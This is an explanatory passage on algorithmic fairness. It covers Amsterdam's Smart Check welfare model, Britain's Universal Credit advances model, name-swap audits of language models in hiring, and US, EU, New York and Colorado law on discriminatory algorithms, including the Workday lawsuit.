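| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

This is the same pattern as in COMPAS. Flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, yet non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were far more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off by the city's measure and 70% worse off by the false positive rate.

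The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data deserved investigation. If the city had met its criterion exactly by lowering the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the false positive rates would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. Blameless non-Dutch applicants would still have been more likely to be flagged. The criterion has a practical advantage, because an auditor can calculate it without knowing which unflagged applications contained errors.

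### Correcting the first version

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the model did not use nationality or gender, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

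The city also measured its caseworkers, which few developers do. They erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training records by nationality and outcome. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. On its *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city promised more equal treatment than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

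But the gap in predictive values between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially. So had the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not checked. Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls the first side effect mathematically guaranteed. The impossibility theorems rule out satisfying all the criteria at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. The developers just had no reason to expect that reweighting by nationality would do this.

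Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain districts.

### The pilot

In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

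The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a hypothetical model flags 60% of faulty applications and 30% of sound ones. If 500 of 1,000 applications are faulty, it makes 300 correct flags and 150 wrong ones. If only 100 are faulty, it makes 60 correct flags and 270 wrong ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed this part of the problem, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

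Chance may have played a part in the gap between women and men, but judging this requires the counts as well as the percentage. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women, and a fair model would produce a difference that large about 15% of the time. If it had wrongly flagged 240 men, the same percentage gap would be very hard to attribute to chance.

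The city's own account is more favourable to the model. A project page on openresearch.amsterdam summarises the final evaluation from the end of 2023, which found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance finding contradicts Lighthouse Reports. The disagreement is hard to resolve partly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no human decisions on the same applications for comparison. The Pulitzer Center's article, however, describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' version is easier to check because it has published its data and code, but its figures also come from the city, which ran the tests for the journalists and could not fully reproduce some of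 its own earlier results.

### The clients' council and the decision to stop

The people Smart Check was meant to score had opposed it from early on. In late 2021, the developers presented the plan to Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It objected that using a person's year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that the city was processing too much personal data, and that nobody had democratic control over the project. It also wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

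The developers removed age and some other variables and continued the project. The elected city council did not hear about it until March 2023, the month the city had set for the pilot to start.

In November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he could hardly have defended an algorithm whose pilot showed "enormous bias". The city's own evaluation did not go that far, but a city that has promised not to discriminate may reasonably stop using a model when it can't tell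 whether the model discriminates. The council agreed the following April. By a rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

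### A fraud model that Britain kept

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reached the opposite decision about a comparable tool. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment, and a model flags requests that may be fraudulent. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports fairness figures for the year to March 2025, when the department paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants.

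The department compares each group with the largest one on how often the model flags its members and how often staff then reject the flagged requests as fraudulent. It counts the result as good if both figures move in the same direction, so a group may be flagged more often if its flags are also more often correct. The department borrows the four-fifths rule to decide which gaps matter, and calls a ratio "notable" if it falls outside 0.80 to 1.25.

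People under 35 passed: they were flagged more often than 35-to-44-year-olds, but their flags were also more often correct. Some other age groups were flagged more often but less often correctly, which suggests that the model flagged them on weaker evidence. Non-UK nationals were also flagged more often. According to the results section, their flags were as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, which would satisfy predictive parity. But the assessment's conclusion lists them among the groups whose flags were less often correct, which contradicts the results section. The department decided to retrain the model and keep it running in the meantime.

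Amsterdam's first model would probably have passed the British test, since it flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and was more often right about them. Amsterdam rejected the model because of its effect on honest applicants, which the British test does not measure. The British department could estimate this effect, because it also sends a random sample of requests to staff, which should show how honest claimants fare whether or not the model flags them.

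The British decision is easier to defend because a flag has milder consequences for people. Staff don't know whether a request came from the model or the random sample, and legitimate claimants whom the model flags typically wait one extra day. But the one-day figure covers only people whose requests staff later approved. If staff wrongly reject one group's requests more often, those rejections will appear in the figures as correct flags by the model.

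Age is also the only legally protected characteristic in the published analysis, because too few flagged claimants had answered the department's equality questions. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In August 2026 the IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, said that the department had satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. As with Smart Check, which did not use nationality either, leaving it out of the model does not rule out disparities by nationality.

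### When a model has no fixed task

Smart Check and the British model each do one job for one population, and staff eventually record an outcome. The same large language model can rank CVs and advise landlords. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024), Jacy Anthis, Kristian Lum and colleagues argue that each of the main technical definitions of fairness either makes no sense for such a model or is unworkable in practice.

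The group criteria need a decision D, an outcome Y and a population in which to count them. If someone asks a model to improve a cover letter, there is no decision, and it's unclear what would count as the outcome. Where there is a decision, a result for one use is weak evidence about another. A model might select men and women equally for nursing jobs but not for engineering jobs, or treat them equally in one country's applications but not in another's. With 50 uses, 20 populations and ten protected attributes, a developer would have 10,000 combinations to check. Unawareness also fails, because ordinary text contains many clues to who wrote it or whom it describes.

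Anthis and colleagues recommend testing models in specific contexts, setting standards for what developers are responsible for, and involving the people affected. Their argument supports a narrower claim than their title does. Nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair for every use, but an employer that uses one to screen applicants for a particular job can audit that use much as Amsterdam audited Smart Check. The employer has a specific task and population, and will eventually have outcomes for the people it hires.

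### Swapping names on job applications

Most audits of language models in hiring do without outcomes. They adapt the older audit studies of employers:

1. Take a set of CVs and a job description.
2. Give each CV a name that people associate with a particular sex or race, and change nothing else.
3. Ask the model to score the CVs or choose between them, repeat with other names, and compare the results.

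In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, and scored Black men lower. The researchers estimate that this would change otherwise similar candidates' chances of being hired by one to three percentage points. A three-point gap is small if an employer hires half its applicants, but large if it hires 5%.

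Other audits disagree about which groups the models favour. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and women's names in only 11%. These are percentages of statistical tests, not of applicants, so they measure how consistent the preference was, not how large. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found the reverse with newer chat models. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but no longer worked with these details added.

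Auditors reach different results partly because they test different models and partly because they ask different questions. David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions and swapped the male and female names between them. Every model chose the woman more often, but when the models rated the same CVs one at a time, the gender gap was negligible. These results are compatible because, if two CVs are otherwise equal, even a difference of 0.01 points decides which one comes first. An audit of separate scores can therefore miss a bias that appears when an employer asks for the best candidate. An employer can't assume that a published result, in either direction, applies to its own model and instructions, particularly as these audits tested models from 2025 or earlier.

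Name swaps can also understate discrimination, as Kusner and Loftus warn. If a model marks down gaps in employment, changing Emily to Greg on a CV with a two-year gap leaves the score the same, but women will still lose more jobs under the rule if more of them took time off to raise children. Karvonen and Marks found that models also responded to clues such as the candidate's college, which a name swap doesn't change. They reduced the gaps between groups to below 2.5% by finding and neutralising the patterns inside a model that represent race and gender. That doesn't remove the effects of past discrimination on the CV itself. Name swaps also provide little evidence in disputes over real hiring tools, such as the lawsuit against the software company Workday, because these disputes concern whole groups of applicants with different CVs.

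### Kusner and Loftus's five recommendations

In a 2020 comment, Kusner and Loftus advised people who build such systems to have statisticians collaborate with lawyers and social scientists, so that models reflect how unfairness arises. Amsterdam followed more of their advice than most, bringing together data scientists, fraud investigators, privacy officials and academics. But the developers chose to correct the first model by reweighting, which doesn't require explaining why it flagged so many migrants. Without an explanation, they had little basis for predicting whether the correction would hold up on new applicants.

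To involve the people affected, Kusner and Loftus propose a rotating panel of stakeholders to investigate the effects of algorithmic decisions. They don't say what should happen if the panel rejects the whole project. A panel in Amsterdam did reject one, and the city treated the objection as advice on which variables to drop. Better procedures may not persuade people who object to a project entirely. *Automatically disadvantaged*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a study of benefit recipients in which offering a right of appeal raised trust in AI decisions only slightly.

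They also call for a more equitable workforce, because the under-representation of women and minorities in the field contributes to unfair algorithms. The Amsterdam case offers only weak evidence for this. The city's bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children, and journalists found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often. The team might have thought to check this if it had included more people like Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s.

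Kusner and Loftus advise recognising when an algorithm is inappropriate, and people in Amsterdam disagreed about whether theirs was. One of Kusner and Loftus's warning signs is that earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response, but that did not happen in Amsterdam. De Zwart and the Participation Council thought the project was wrong from the start, whatever the tests found. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than caseworkers. That is a good reason to correct the caseworkers, but it doesn't justify a model that performed no better than they did. De Zwart suggests using the same skills to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A mistake would then lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit.

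Governments differ most on the last recommendation, which is to invite criticism. Amsterdam released its code and documents as soon as journalists asked. In Britain, campaigners obtained the February 2024 analysis through a freedom of information request, and the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

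## What discrimination law requires of an algorithm

Amsterdam and Britain's benefits department each chose their own fairness criterion. Discrimination law limits that choice but rarely settles it because, as Zehlike and colleagues point out, the law generally forbids discrimination without favouring one fairness metric over another. A developer has to work out which statistics a court would consider important, and whether the law allows the correction that seems necessary in light of them.

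### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, such as rejecting an applicant for being over 50. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that excludes one group more than others without sufficient justification.

The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they had much to do with the work. The Court held them illegal whatever the company had intended, and Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. A hiring case now has up to three stages:

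1. The applicant shows that a specific practice causes a substantial difference in results between groups.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less impact, and that the employer refused to adopt.

The statistical criteria match these legal questions only loosely.

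| Legal question | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|
| Did the employer use the attribute? | Unawareness |
| Do the groups get different results? | Demographic parity |
| Does the practice predict performance at work? | Predictive accuracy, and sufficiency if a score means the same in every group |
| Would another practice do the job with less impact? | None, since this requires comparing models |

Equalized odds has no clear place in the table. Courts often compare only qualified applicants, which is closer to equality of opportunity, but they judge qualification by what the employer could know at the time, whereas equality of opportunity depends on how people later performed. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS is easier to translate into legal terms because it resembles an employer's answer that a test predicts what it is supposed to predict.

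Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst applied this doctrine to data mining in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). They described how a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, for instance because of a badly chosen outcome to predict, biased past decisions in the training data, or proxies for group membership. Disparate treatment law would miss most such cases. Disparate impact law looked more promising, but they doubted it would help much, because models are built to predict a chosen outcome, and if that outcome is job-related, the employer can usually show that the model predicts it.

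Their worry is most serious when the outcome itself is biased. A model might accurately predict who will stay for five years at a firm that drives women out. An applicant's best option would then be to propose a better alternative, as Obermeyer's team did when they trained a model to predict illness instead of health costs. But an applicant can rarely retrain an employer's model to prove that the alternative works.

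### Correcting a score by group

A developer who finds a disparity can set a separate threshold for each group. This may reduce disparate impact, but it also decides people's cases partly by their group, which is disparate treatment on its face. Xiang, in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, finds this tension throughout the technical literature. Most methods for reducing bias use protected attributes or proxies, while American courts strongly prefer decisions that ignore them.

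Xiang connects the tension to an old disagreement over what discrimination law is for. On the anti-classification view, the law should stop people from being sorted by race or sex. On the anti-subordination view, it should break down hierarchies between groups, even if that means taking group membership into account. A court that takes the anti-classification view could approve a biased algorithm and strike down an attempt to correct it.

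In 1991, Congress barred employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is unclear whether every hiring algorithm counts as such a test, but an employer that set thresholds by race would be taking a serious legal risk.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from promotion exams in New Haven's fire department. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%). The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment. An employer can discard results for this reason only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case.

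The Court left employers free to consider fairness while they design a test. A developer who compares several models before launch and picks an equally accurate one with less disparate impact therefore seems to be in a stronger legal position than an employer who changes the results of people it has already scored. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either practice for an algorithm.

Xiang describes a 2019 proposal by the Department of Housing and Urban Development to make unawareness a formal legal defence in housing. It would have protected a company from disparate impact claims if its model predicted a valid objective, such as credit risk, and did not rely on protected attributes or close proxies for them. The department dropped this provision in 2020, calling it premature. A similar rule for medicine might have protected the health-cost algorithm, which did not use race and predicted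 costs accurately.

Xiang proposes a causal solution. American statutes define discrimination as acting "because of" an attribute, and in a 2015 housing case the Supreme Court required a causal connection between a policy and a disparity. A court could therefore distinguish using race to cancel its effects on the data from using race to make those effects worse. The proposal fits the wording of the statutes, but judges would have to choose between experts' causal graphs, and the data often can't show which graph is right. Courts would also have to accept that a well-meant use of race differs from other uses, and *Ricci* offers little support for that distinction.

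### What the four-fifths rule decides

Agencies use the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to examine. It comes from guidelines, not a statute, so it does not bind the courts, which often look at statistical significance instead. It also applies only to the first stage of a case, which concerns the difference in results.

*Ricci* shows that the ratio of pass rates does not by itself decide a disparate impact case. The Black pass rate on the lieutenants' exam was 54% of the white rate, far below four-fifths. The Court accepted that this was enough to start a case, but it did not accept that the city would have lost. The exams were job-related, and the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative that it had refused to use. An employer can therefore win despite a ratio of 0.54. Even a ratio of 0.85 can lead to liability if the gap is statistically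 significant and the practice has no good justification.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and the attorney general to begin repealing the regulations behind them. The EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, then moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to take disparate impact out of its rules on credit discrimination.

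In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive its funding. These include many police forces and courts, so the repeal matters for tools like COMPAS. Because private individuals have been unable to sue under the rules since 2001, the repeal removed the only means of enforcing them.

In employment, by contrast, workers can still bring disparate impact suits themselves, because a president can't repeal a statute. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion against the hiring guidelines guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges. The main effect is that applicants now have to find their own lawyers, experts and data, which is hard to do, as the largest such case shows.

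### The Workday case

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its platform and getting none. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections allegedly arrived within hours. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race.

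In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The ruling left open the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. Lin reasoned that the number and timing of Mobley's rejections made it plausible that the software was screening him out for something other than his qualifications.

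That is a low bar, and the rejections alone are weak evidence. The plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, a hundred rejections in a row would be very unlikely for an average applicant, but most people who apply a hundred times are those whom employers keep turning down. One person's record also can't show how a tool treats a group.

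In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin reasoned that whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40 can be decided for everyone at once, even if employers rely on its recommendations to different degrees. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

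Lin made three further rulings in 2026:

- In March, Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, explains that Workday had relied on Congress's failure to pass an amendment saying so.
- In June, Lin held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that Lin also kept a claim that the software detects illness through proxies such as medical leave. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.
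- In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools have a disparate impact, whether any such impact is justified, or whether Workday is liable. In September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to sue on behalf of much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed that request in November and asked Lin to break up the age group. A hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

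Workday publicly defends its technology by saying that it considers only job qualifications, not protected traits (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). This unawareness argument is a defence only against a charge of disparate treatment.

The company's arguments in court are stronger. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's claim that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the case. Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from rejection alone, but it does not show that the features had no effect. Most applications fail everywhere, so only a comparison of rejection rates would reveal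 a difference. Even if the plaintiffs prove an impact, age discrimination law gives employers a broader defence than the law on race and sex, because a reasonable factor other than age is enough.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, even if no one has sued. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

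The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects people, this is the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Both versions measure demographic parity. The law requires no outcome data, so an audit can't reveal unequal error rates or a score that means different things for different groups. The law also leaves out age and disability, two of the main grounds in the Workday case.

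The median can also hide the disparity that matters to applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women's interview rate is a third of men's, but the audit's impact ratio would still be 0.92.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though the figure might help an applicant who sues. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

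Compliance appears to be poor. In a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement, the state comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the responsible city department had already checked. They found at least 17 potential violations, while the department had found one problem. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Not all the others were breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or has concluded that it doesn't apply.

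### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) describes the new law, SB 26-189, as narrower and gives its compliance date as 1 January 2027.

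Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, sets out the main duties. A company must tell people before it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against them, it must explain the decision and the tool's role within 30 days and tell them how to ask for a human review. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, notes that for banks this includes showing customers the data the AI used to refuse a loan.

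These duties help an individual challenge a mistake, but they do not require anyone to compare groups. A woman refused a loan could correct a wrong income figure without learning that the lender refuses women twice as often as men. The law also addresses who is responsible, the question raised by the Workday case. In suits under the state's discrimination laws, the developer and the company using the tool share liability according to their fault, and the developer is liable only if the company used the tool as intended. The attorney general enforces the new law itself, and individuals can't sue under it. Until 2030, companies generally have 60 days to fix a violation.

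The start date for enforcement is uncertain. Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules in August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law. Connecticut has taken a simpler step, and since October 2026 employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

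### The European Union's AI Act

European law has its own versions of the two American ideas, called direct and indirect discrimination. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools used for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and assessing the risk of reoffending. Developers must manage risks to fundamental rights, check their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases.

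The Act does not specify which fairness criterion to use or how large a gap is acceptable. Under it, Smart Check's developers could have cited their equal false positive share while a critic cited the unequal false positive rates.

These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would have until August 2028.

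The Act also removes one obstacle to bias testing. EU data protection law generally prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health and religion, without a specific exemption. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. They must restrict access, keep the data from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so developers could already use them to test for bias under the ordinary data rules.

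### When nobody has the group data

Every group criterion requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many organisations don't know. Xiang reports that people who work on fairness rarely have access to demographic data outside fields where the law requires its collection. American lenders, for example, have to record race and sex for mortgages but generally may not ask about them for other consumer loans. Companies that serve American schools typically can't collect such data because of privacy law or school policy. Other firms could collect it but fear lawsuits, since the data could prove a disparity or suggest that they had used race in their decisions.

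Even a federal lawsuit has not given the plaintiffs access to Workday's bias-testing data. In 2025, Workday told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that it had no group membership information for the data it used to test its models for bias (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). It also says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. Both statements could be true if Workday infers applicants' groups or tests with invented applicants, but the plaintiffs can't check. A magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice.

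The plaintiffs also asked for the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge refused because Workday does not control those records. Some of the customers had already told the plaintiffs to get them from Workday. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim based on age. By November, Workday could argue that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it.

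An auditor without group data can guess people's race from their names and addresses, but wrong guesses tend to hide disparities. Suppose a tool selects 40% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. If the auditor classifies 80% of each group correctly, and the mistakes are unrelated to selection, the measured rates are 38% and 32%. The measured ratio rises to 0.84, and the tool passes.
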